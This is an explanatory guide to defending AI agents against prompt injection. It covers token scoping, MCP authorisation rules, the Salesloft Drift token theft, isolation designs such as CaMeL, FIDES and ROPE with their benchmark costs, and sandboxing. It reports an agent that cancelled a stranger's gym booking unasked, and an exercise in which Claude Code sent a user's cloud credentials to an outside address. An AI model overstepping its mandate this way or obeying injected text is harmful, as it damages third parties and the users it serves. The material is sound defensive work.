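Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. Under this scheme, the user gives the compiler a capability for her output file instead of a file name. She can't give it a capability for the billing file because she never had one.

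When the support agent looks up an account, the ticket may supply the account number while the agent's credential supplies the permission. In the compiler example, the user likewise supplied the file name and the compiler's licence supplied the permission. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) draws the same parallel and recommends capabilities for agents.

An agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler in one respect, because a model produces all its calls from one context window. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, so they could choose the right authority for each. If the host relied on the model to identify whom a call was for, deceptive text in a ticket could influence both the call and that identification. Ordinary code outside the model therefore has to choose the authority.

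### What a valid token proves

Authentication establishes who is making a call, and authorisation establishes what the caller may do. Intent is about whose wishes the call serves. An access token, a piece of text that a program presents to show it has permission, helps with authentication and authorisation but not with intent.

MCP uses the OAuth standard, in which an authorization server issues tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation says, roughly, that this server establishes who the caller is and what access they have received. The tool server then validates the token, checks that it is the token's intended recipient, and applies its own rules. It would do the same if a hostile ticket made the support agent look up a stranger's account.

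| Question | Where the server can find the answer | Answer for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | The token | The support agent, which is correct |
| May the caller read this account? | The token and the server's own rules | Yes, if the agent may read every account |
| Whose wish does the call serve? | Nowhere | The attacker's, but the call looks the same as one that a worker wanted |

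Stricter token checks would not expose the deception, because the token is genuine. What the company can do is issue tokens that permit less.

### Three ways to give the support agent access

| Arrangement | Permissions the agent uses | Worst result if a ticket deceives the model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | The agent's own, the same for every request | The attacker obtains any customer's records, and with enough calls everyone's |
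| The requesting worker's full permissions | Everything that worker may do | The attacker can use any of the worker's permissions that the agent's tools can exercise, possibly including refunds and account changes |
| A short-lived token for one record | Reading the account behind the current ticket | The attacker obtains that customer's record |

The shared account is the easiest to set up because it needs only one key. It also works at night, when no support worker is logged in. But the database can't distinguish between requests from a trainee, a manager and a ticket.

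If an agent uses the permissions of the worker it is acting for, the worker cannot get it to do anything they are not allowed to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. It could not have done so with the permissions of the insider, who does not belong to the privileged IT group.

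Running an agent with the permissions of the support worker using it protects much less against indirect injection, where an attacker writes instructions into a ticket, than against a dishonest worker. If support workers can open every account and issue refunds, a deceived agent with their permissions may be more dangerous than one using a shared account that can only read. The log will also record the agent's actions under the name of a worker who didn't know about them.

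The single-record token comes closest to Hardy's capability. It could work as follows.

1. The customer logs in to open a ticket, so the company's systems know which account it concerns.
2. When a worker gives the ticket to the agent, the host requests a token that allows reading that account for ten minutes. The model takes no part in this.
3. The model calls the lookup tool without an account number, and the tool server takes the number from the token.
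4. After ten minutes the token stops working.

The arrangement would be pointless if the model could choose the account number for which the host requests a token. It also fails if the company identifies customers by an email's sender address, which an attacker may be able to forge.

Even this token leaves some risk. If a customer pastes in a fraudster's message that contains instructions for the agent, the agent could send that customer's record to the fraudster. The token also doesn't limit the email tool, so a deceived agent could still send false refund notices. The ticket reader needs its own limit, or the agent could read other customers' details in their tickets.

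Short token lifetimes limit what a thief can read, but how much they help depends on how long the thief has access. Suppose a company has 200,000 customers and handles 2,000 tickets a day, spread evenly, and each ticket gets a token that opens one customer's record for ten minutes. At any moment, about 2,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 14 tokens are valid. A thief who copies the stored tokens once can read about 14 records, whereas the key to a shared account would give access to all 200,000. A thief who can copy new tokens for ten days could read up to 20,000 records. A thief who takes over the system that issues the tokens could read every record, so that system needs the strongest protection.

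### Stale permissions and separate identities

A token records an earlier decision, which can go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented case close to the running example. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and uses tools to retrieve account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on cached permission decisions, the attacker reaches account-management functions that should require a fresh check on every request. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

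A ten-minute token limits how long an outdated authorization decision stays in effect, but a caller could still issue a refund in that time. For actions that are hard to reverse, the server should check the caller's current permissions on every call, even when the token is still valid.

In the same guidance, the procurement agent's excessive permissions let an attacker approve payments. The organisation had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluated its permissions only when it deployed the agent. Other agents came to trust its output. If the organisation had given each tool a separate, narrow credential, taking over one minor tool would not by itself have let the attacker change contracts.

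The agencies recommend that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. The operator keeps a registry of agents and their roles, and refuses access to any agent or key not listed. The support desk could then cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the staff. Its logs could also record both the agent and the worker it acted for, so that the worker isn't blamed for every call. However, a separate identity does not reveal that an agent has been deceived, because the agent still has the right keys.

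In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a concept paper about how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify agents and control their access. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements, so for now companies have to build their own systems for agent identity and access from standards such as OAuth.

### Scopes, and tokens that work on only one server

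An OAuth scope names a permission, such as reading files. Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent's client obtains one. The client calls a protected server without a token, and the server rejects the request and should list the scopes it needs. The client then sends the user to the authorization server to log in and approve access. If a later call needs another scope, the server rejects that call and the client can request a broader token, a process known in MCP as step-up authorization.

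Two details of this procedure can undermine least privilege. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. And when a client requests a broader token, it should include the scopes it requested before, so its permissions tend to grow as it works. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns server developers against advertising every scope and against catch-all scopes such as "full-access", both of which reviewers can check for in a few minutes.

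Step-up authorisation can also expose an attack. If a ticket contains an instruction to issue a refund and the support agent's token doesn't cover refunds, the worker sees an unexpected request for permission to issue them. But starting an unattended agent with a narrow token adds little protection if its software can obtain a broader one automatically.

A token's scopes usually describe kinds of action. A scope that allows reading accounts would normally cover every account, so limiting a token to one record requires the server to also check which record the token is for. Model Context Protocol lists relying on scopes without such server-side checks as a common mistake.

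A token should also work on only one server. Otherwise, an attacker who compromised the web-page fetcher's server could take a token the agent sent there and use it on the account database. The client must specify the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. By June 2025, before the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol already required clients to specify the server. How well the restriction works depends partly on whether the authorization server supports it.

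A tool server must not pass the agent's token on to another service. Suppose the account-lookup server needs payment data and forwards the token it received to the payments service. If the payments service accepts it, anyone who steals the token can call that service directly and avoid any rate limits or checks in the lookup server. The payments log may also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an investigation harder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore forbids forwarding. The lookup server must instead get a separate token from the payments service's authorization server.

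### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

A token works for anyone who holds it, and in August 2025 a theft of tokens affected several hundred companies. The tokens were for Drift, an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft that answers visitors on corporate websites and connects to other systems. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

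According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June, reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens that customers had issued for their integrations. Google knew of at least 700 victims, including the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Even thorough testing of a company's chatbot for prompt injection would not have reduced its exposure, because the attacker did not need to deceive a model.

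The stolen data came largely from support tickets. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched it for passwords and cloud keys, which could give access to other systems. A support desk should assume that its tickets contain credentials, because customers paste them in when they ask for help.

Restricting each token to one server would not have helped much, since the attacker used Salesforce tokens on Salesforce. The breadth of access mattered more. In one query, the attacker requested up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration, but reached only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, because those tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, not for the rest of a customer's email.

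On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so a short-lived access token offers little protection if a thief can also use the refresh token. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention the token theft. Google published its warning six days later. A company that keeps its own list of which suppliers hold its tokens, and knows how to revoke them, can act without waiting for such a notice.

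### What the 2026 authorisation rules change

MCP's July 2026 rules mainly protect the process of obtaining a token. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker could control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send them a login code or token that an honest server issued. The client must now record which server it expects an answer from and check that the answer names that server as the issuer. The check has a gap because servers *should* name themselves but don't have to. If a server neither names itself nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds anyway. A later revision of MCP is expected to make the name compulsory.

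According to Model Context Protocol (2026), clients can no longer reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The protocol is phasing out an older method by which clients register themselves automatically. Instead, a client identifies itself with a web address where it publishes its details.

Authorisation is optional. A server that runs on the same machine as the host and communicates over stdio should not use the OAuth procedure, and instead takes its credentials from its environment. If the company runs its account-lookup server this way, the OAuth rules won't stop an engineer from giving it a permanent key to the whole database.

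Each employee also has to approve each tool server separately, which is a problem for companies with many employees. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that an MCP extension to replace these individual approvals was stable. With the extension, an administrator decides which groups of employees may use which servers. When an employee logs in, the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, vouches for the employee in a signed statement. The client exchanges this statement for an access token without showing the employee an approval screen. The service behind the tools can still limit that token. Atlassian, for example, checks the statement and issues its own token with its own scopes, though its support for the extension was still in private beta when it described this.

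The extension gives a security team one place to set policy and one record of access decisions. It also makes employees less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic and Visual Studio Code have added it to their clients.

But the extension grants access according to an employee's groups and roles, so it resembles letting the support agent use a worker's full permissions. On first login, it also connects every server the administrator has enabled. An employee who needed two tools might start with ten, creating more possible theft paths. An administrator can avoid this by enabling servers for small groups with a specific need. None of these changes lets a server detect that a ticket prompted a call.

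### A gym booking that went wrong without an attacker

Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, connected OpenClaw to Anthropic's Claude and asked it to book a popular class at an Australian gym. The assistant removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the assistant could also book months too far ahead because the website displayed the gym's limits but the system behind it did not enforce them.

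Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. IBTimes UK writes that Andrew took first place, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's message that he had moved from fourth to third. The quotation is better evidence, and it is also more consistent with the removal of one person ahead of him.

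The gym's system failed at authorisation, because it should have let customers cancel only their own bookings. The agent also misjudged Andrew's intent. He had asked whether he could move up, and NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* notes that he had not asked the agent to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) considers the case an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

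Intent is also a difficult legal question here. IBTimes UK identifies three Australian computer offences that might cover such conduct, but each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked about a place in a class. No one has reported any charges.

A narrower token might not have prevented this, because a system that ignores who owns a booking may also ignore the token's limits. Asking Andrew to approve the cancellation would have given him a chance to stop it. The support company should also consider the gym's position, because its own customers may send agents to its website, and those agents may find any missing check much faster than the customers would have.

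### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

A product team may object that people use agents because nobody can predict which steps a task will require, and that an agent that keeps being refused is no better than a web form. The objection has some merit. When Carleton announced the June extension, the MCP project called repeated approval requests one of the biggest difficulties for companies and said they led people to use fragile workarounds. The organisation in the procurement scenario also granted broad access to avoid friction.

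An agent can have narrow permissions for each task and still handle many tasks. The support agent can work on 2,000 accounts in a day, using a different token for each. Because the host derives each token from the ticket, no worker has to approve anything. Setting this up mostly takes engineering work, since the company has to link tickets to verified accounts and change the lookup server.

Where approval is unavoidable, permissions can be broader than the minimum. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server request the scopes for the current operation together with related ones that people often need at the same time. This exposes slightly more data but interrupts the user less often, and a user who sees fewer requests may read them more carefully.

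Some support work needs broader access. If a customer has three business accounts, the host can request a token that covers only those three. If a worker wants to know how many other customers the company charged twice in September, ordinary code can run a fixed query and return only the count, so the agent never sees those customers' records. The company can check a month of old tickets to find out how many would have needed access to more than one account. If only a few did, it can pass such tickets to a person.

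The objection is strongest for open-ended work, such as investigating an unfamiliar fault across many systems, where nobody can list beforehand which records the agent will need. An agent doing this work may need broad permission to read. The company can still withhold permission to change anything, and keep strangers' tickets and web pages out of its session.

Hardy's colleagues similarly feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. Hardy reports that their capability-based systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He worked for the company that built those systems, and storage is not the main overhead for an agent. But the support agent's lookup tool also becomes simpler when it no longer accepts an account number, since neither the model nor an attacker can then supply the wrong one.

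## System designs that restrict what a deceived model can do

A lookup tool that accepts no account number stays safe even when a ticket has completely deceived the model. Designers can build a whole agent on the same principle by assuming that some text will deceive the model and enforcing the important limits in ordinary code, which applies the same rules whatever a ticket contains.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a strict version of the principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents, each of which trades some flexibility for resistance to injection.

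### Six patterns and the tasks they rule out

The most restrictive design is an action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the result. A customer who asks about an order gets a link to it, and nothing written in the order can influence the model. But this agent could not help the customer who was charged twice, because it could not read her payments. It would also reject any request its developers had not anticipated.

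In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the host then carries them out. Untrusted text in a ticket, for example, can't add a call to the list, but it can still change a call's contents, such as the wording of an email. The pattern can't be used for tasks in which each result determines the next tool, such as tracing a fault from one system to another.

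The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model call that can return only a restricted answer, such as a number or yes/no. A second step combines the answers. If the support desk wants to know how many of yesterday's tickets mention a double charge, a hostile ticket can falsify only its own answer. However, the agent can't notice that two customers have described the same fault in different words, because no call reads both tickets.

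In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text so that the privileged model never has to. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables. The privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, and ordinary code fills in the content when the tool runs. An attacker can falsify the content of a variable but can't choose the tools. The pattern fails when the privileged model has to understand the text to decide what to do.

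The code-then-execute pattern has the model write a complete program at the start instead of a list of steps. A program can repeat steps and make calculations, so it suits more complicated tasks, but it still can't include a step that the model didn't plan in advance.

Context minimisation removes text from the context window once the agent has used it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to make the agent offer a huge discount. The model turns the question into a database query, and the software deletes the question. The model then writes its answer from the query results alone, so the demand for a discount can't affect the wording. The answer also can't take account of legitimate details that the query left out, so the pattern suits routine questions better than complicated complaints.

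Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the action selector and context minimisation to a customer-service chatbot that customers type to directly. The support agent instead works for a member of staff and reads messages from strangers, so it is more like the email assistant in another of their case studies. For that assistant, they consider planning in advance, writing a program and using two models. They expect little loss of usefulness, because untrusted text should rarely determine which actions an email assistant takes or in what order. Whether the same is true of a support desk depends on how staff phrase their requests.

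### How CaMeL would answer the double-charge ticket

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two-model and program-writing patterns. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL corrects a flaw in his own proposal. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another one. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the attacker's text. CaMeL prevents this by tracking where each value came from.

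Suppose a support worker asks the agent to check the payments for the month that the customer mentions in her ticket, and to email her an answer. A planning model, which corresponds to Willison's privileged model, receives this request and the tool descriptions but not the ticket. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
customer = verified_customer(current_ticket)
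text     = read_ticket(current_ticket)
month    = reading_model("Which month?", text, answer_type = month)
payments = look_up_payments(customer, month)
reply    = reading_model("Draft an answer", text, payments)
send_email(recipient = customer.email, body = reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program one line at a time.

1. It gets the customer's details from the company's verified records and labels them with that origin.
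2. It fetches the ticket and labels the text as written by a customer.
3. It passes the text to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer with a month. The answer inherits the ticket's label, since the ticket could have influenced it.
4. It looks up the payments and records who may read them, in this case the customer and the support staff.
5. It has the reading model draft a reply. The draft inherits the labels of both the ticket and the payments.
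6. It compares the email with the company's policy before sending it.

A policy for the email tool could be as short as this:

```
before send_email(recipient, body):
    if recipient did not come from the verified customer record:
        ask the support worker
    else if recipient may not read everything that body was made from:
        refuse
    else:
        send
```

Suppose the ticket contains instructions to send another customer's payments to an outside address. The reading model might follow them, but it can't call a tool, so it can only write something strange in the draft. The program has no line that looks up a second account. If the worker had asked the agent to copy in an accountant whom the customer names, the accountant's address would carry the ticket's label, and the interpreter would stop and ask for confirmation.

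With a similar policy, the interpreter could refuse any web address that the program had built from account data, so the web-page fetcher could no longer send that data out.

The split between models also has a privacy benefit. The planning model needs to be capable, but it receives only the worker's request. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a smaller reading model could run on the user's machine, so that the planning model's supplier never receives the private data.

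### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which rules enforced outside the model restrict where data may go based on where it came from. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), applies the idea more explicitly. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

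When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the customer and support staff may read a ticket, and support staff and the fraud team may read an internal note, only support staff may read a reply based on both. FIDES would block that reply from being sent to the customer, even if it revealed nothing from the note, because the reply's labels depend only on its sources.

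Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text could have influenced it. The second permits the agent to send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy alone would not prevent injection. A ticket could still make the agent send a pointless email, but the policy would stop the email from leaking anything. A company can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message body to draw on a web page.

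In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing a whole program first. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the context window, the host stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can have a quarantined model process the variable, or open it and read the text itself. Opening it makes the whole context window untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

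As a compromise between hiding the text and opening it, FIDES also lets the quarantined model answer from a fixed list. The company can decide that such an answer carries too little information to be dangerous. A yes or no gives an attacker control over one bit. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight ticket types carries three. Three bits can't hold an instruction, but the attacker can still pick whichever type is most useful. The company therefore has to make sure that what the agent does for each type is safe for an outsider to trigger.

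### What protection costs on AgentDojo

Researchers mostly evaluate these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for many of their adaptive attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text appears where outside text would naturally occur, such as in the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money has moved.

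The result has at least two parts: how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, and how many of the attacker's. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every task would score perfectly on the second but be useless.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested CaMeL, nine other defences and an undefended agent in the same setup, using five models. It used AgentDojo's fixed attack and an adaptive attack that rewrites its text based only on whether each attempt worked. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Its policies depend on where data came from, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as the policies are correct.

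CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Two of the filters in the same study cut completion by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL's loss on those four must have been at least a quarter. This is consistent with *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES found losses of up to 30%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, still calls the loss "comparatively modest". That may be fair for an agent that handles payments, but completing a quarter fewer tickets would be a noticeable loss for a support desk.

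CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) adapted CaMeL's official version to a shared AgentDojo setup and found it significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters. One reason is that CaMeL has the model write a program, which is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

Adopting only part of the design may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" check that took its policy from the trusted request and applied it to shell commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model. The attack rate with this check could not be distinguished from the rate with no defense. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but a reviewer who hears that a product "uses CaMeL" should ask which parts it includes.

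Costa and colleagues measured the effect of FIDES's policy checks separately from that of its variables. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
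| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. None succeeded against either agent when the checks were on, after Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that AgentDojo misjudged or the policy allowed. The checks provided the security but made the agents less useful, and the variables restored some of that usefulness.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, based on the last two columns. The undefended agent in the first column did much better than FIDES everywhere. The travel result arose because many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

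### Two designs from 2026

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built on top of FIDES, adds the policy to each tool's description and makes the model justify opening a variable. Without the policy information, a model may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual comparison with undefended agents. They argue that such agents need a person's approval for every consequential action in practice, so agents should be compared by how much they can do without asking. With the model o3-mini, an undefended agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing an approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES is less clear when people can approve actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals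 over the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

Some of the reduction in approvals comes from letting the user vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a support worker who vouches for a long ticket also vouches for any instruction buried in it, and the policy will then treat that instruction as trusted. The security results assume that people notice such instructions.

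*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent free to choose its steps and checks only the arguments that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task begins, a model that reads only trusted input decides where each of these values may come from. It can allow three kinds of source: the user's request, a message from an authenticated sender the user named, and protected records such as a payment log. Ordinary code then checks each call that would change something or send data out. The agent may use read-only tools freely.

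If a worker asks the agent to refund a duplicate charge, ROPE could require the amount to appear in the payment log. A ticket claiming a £900 charge would then have no effect unless the log also contained a charge for that amount. The check shows only that a value occurs in an accepted source, not that it is the right value. If the rule accepts any amount in the log, a hostile ticket might still get the agent to refund the wrong payment.

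Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. It completed fewer tasks with three rival defences: 18.3% with DRIFT, which infers the expected course of a task; 15.0% with PFI; and 6.7% with Progent, which generates rules for permitted calls. These results come from ROPE's developers, several of whom also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be welcome. *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models.

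Progent's results show why nobody should combine such figures into one ranking. In *AutoDojo*, Progent lowered completion of AgentDojo's tasks by at most 7 percentage points. The *ROPE* study reports a drop of 40 points on AgentDyn. *INFUSE*, which used another set of tasks, found that Progent cut completion by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. A company needs to test a defence on its own tickets to learn how much it would reduce completion there.

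### What the guarantees leave out

Debenedetti and colleagues write in their own paper that prompt injection is not yet solved. CaMeL and FIDES provide guarantees only for the data flows that the policy describes. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. In the double-charge example, a hostile ticket could make the reading model draft a promise of a large refund. The policy would allow the reply because it would go to the right customer and contain only data that she may read. The company might then have to dispute whether the refund is owed.

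Information can also leak through an agent's choices. If the agent fetches a courier's page only when a customer's account is fully paid up, whoever runs the page learns something about the customer from the request, even if the address contains no private data. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that a rule strict enough to do so would forbid almost any action visible to outsiders after the agent had read something confidential.

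The company also has to write the policies and label the data correctly, and keep both correct as its systems change. If it labels a whole account record as trusted, the checks will let through any instructions in the fields that customers fill in. ROPE deals with this by labelling individual fields, so somebody has to audit each one. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that designs requiring ordinary users to think about security policies make him "deeply nervous".

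A small experiment suggests that what the policy covers matters more than the technology that enforces it. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote the same rules as formal logic, as conventional code and as instructions to a language model. One of their example rules rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. All three versions judged 20 test scenarios correctly. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions, performance fell substantially. Twenty scenarios are too few to establish that a language model can enforce rules safely against an attacker, but missing rules would leave gaps in any of the three versions.

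These designs also assume that tools can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions from the attacks they consider, and Ma and colleagues exclude malicious tools altogether. The postmark-mcp email tool would have passed every check described here.

These designs are most seriously limited on tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. In AgentDojo, such tasks make up 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks, 10% of travel tasks and 5% of workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them by design.

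In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests specify everything, some name the action but leave a detail to outside text ("pay the bill in this file"), and the most open leave the action itself to outside text ("do everything on this to-do list"). With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against 87.5% of the most open tasks, 63.9% of those with a missing detail and 43.3% of those fully specified. ROPE, Progent and DRIFT kept the success rate at or below 11% in every category. Progent and DRIFT did so because they often permit only read-only tools on the most open tasks, which also prevents the agent from doing much of what the user asked.

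The support worker's request, "Deal with this ticket", doesn't give CaMeL's planning model enough information to choose between looking up a payment, resetting a password and asking for more details. The company could solve much of this problem by writing a fixed program for each common type of ticket. The reading model would pick a type from a list, and ordinary code would run the matching program on the account behind the ticket. An attacker could control only which type is picked, so the company would have to ensure that every program is safe for any customer to trigger. A program that explains a charge would be safe, but one that issues a refund would need its own check that a duplicate payment exists. Tickets that fit no type would go to a person.

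### When a company might rely on the model instead

Where these drawbacks are too great, a company may prefer to let a well-trained model work freely and accept some risk. The *AutoDojo* results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this choice better than most. Without a defence, Haiku completed 70.2% of tasks, and the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. Adding DRIFT left the attack's success rate at 0.3% but cut task completion to 45.6%. If a company that handles 2,000 tickets a day saw the same 24.6-point drop, its staff would have about 490 more tickets to handle each day, with no measurable benefit against that attack.

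Resisting a fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure, however, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 1.5% of the time with DRIFT in place. Willison argues that, by the standards of application security, a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure. But no complete fix exists for an agent that must read strangers' text and decide what to do about it, so the company has to choose between an imperfect agent, a restricted one and none.

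The choice should depend mainly on the worst that one successful attack could do. An agent that drafts replies for a worker to send, and can read only the customer's own record, would gain little from CaMeL. Relying on the model is also reasonable for an agent that researches public information and can't change anything. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can read every account and send email unattended, since one successful attack could expose thousands of people.

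The stricter designs may also cause fewer task failures with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects this as models get better at planning and writing code, and the improvement in FIDES with o1 is consistent with this. Most of the evaluations here used small or older models, so a company that rejected such a design because its agent kept failing should test it again when it changes models.

A company can also apply strict checks to a few dangerous calls and leave the rest to the model. For the support agent, ordinary code could set the recipient of each email to the verified customer and limit the lookup to that customer's account. This would barely affect routine work, and the model could still word the reply freely.

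## Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

Rules about whom the support agent may email or which account it may look up apply only to actions that go through the host. A tool server with a command-injection bug or a single malicious line of code can open files and contact other machines without a tool call. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network a program can reach, whatever the program's code tries to do.

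### What each boundary prevents

Suppose the company runs the web-page fetcher in a sandbox and an attacker takes control of it.

| Boundary | What the attacker can't do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the account server's key, or change the agent's settings | Read and misuse anything in the folders the fetcher may open |
| Processes | Take over other programs or read their memory | Misuse the fetcher itself and any program it may start |
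| Network | Contact the company's internal systems or an unapproved website | Misuse the approved websites |

The operating system should enforce these limits, and the NSA recommends isolating each tool with mechanisms such as AppArmor and SELinux on Linux or AppContainers on Windows. The limits also have to cover any program the tool starts, as they do in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, according to its documentation.

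File isolation alone doesn't prevent theft, because a useful program needs access to some files. A tool restricted to one folder of customer records can't damage the rest of the machine, but with an open network connection it can send the whole folder to a stranger. Network limits alone aren't enough either. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

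An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed why both file and network limits matter. *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. It had little reason to refuse because the request came from its own user. A file rule could have hidden the credentials, and a network rule could have blocked the transfer.

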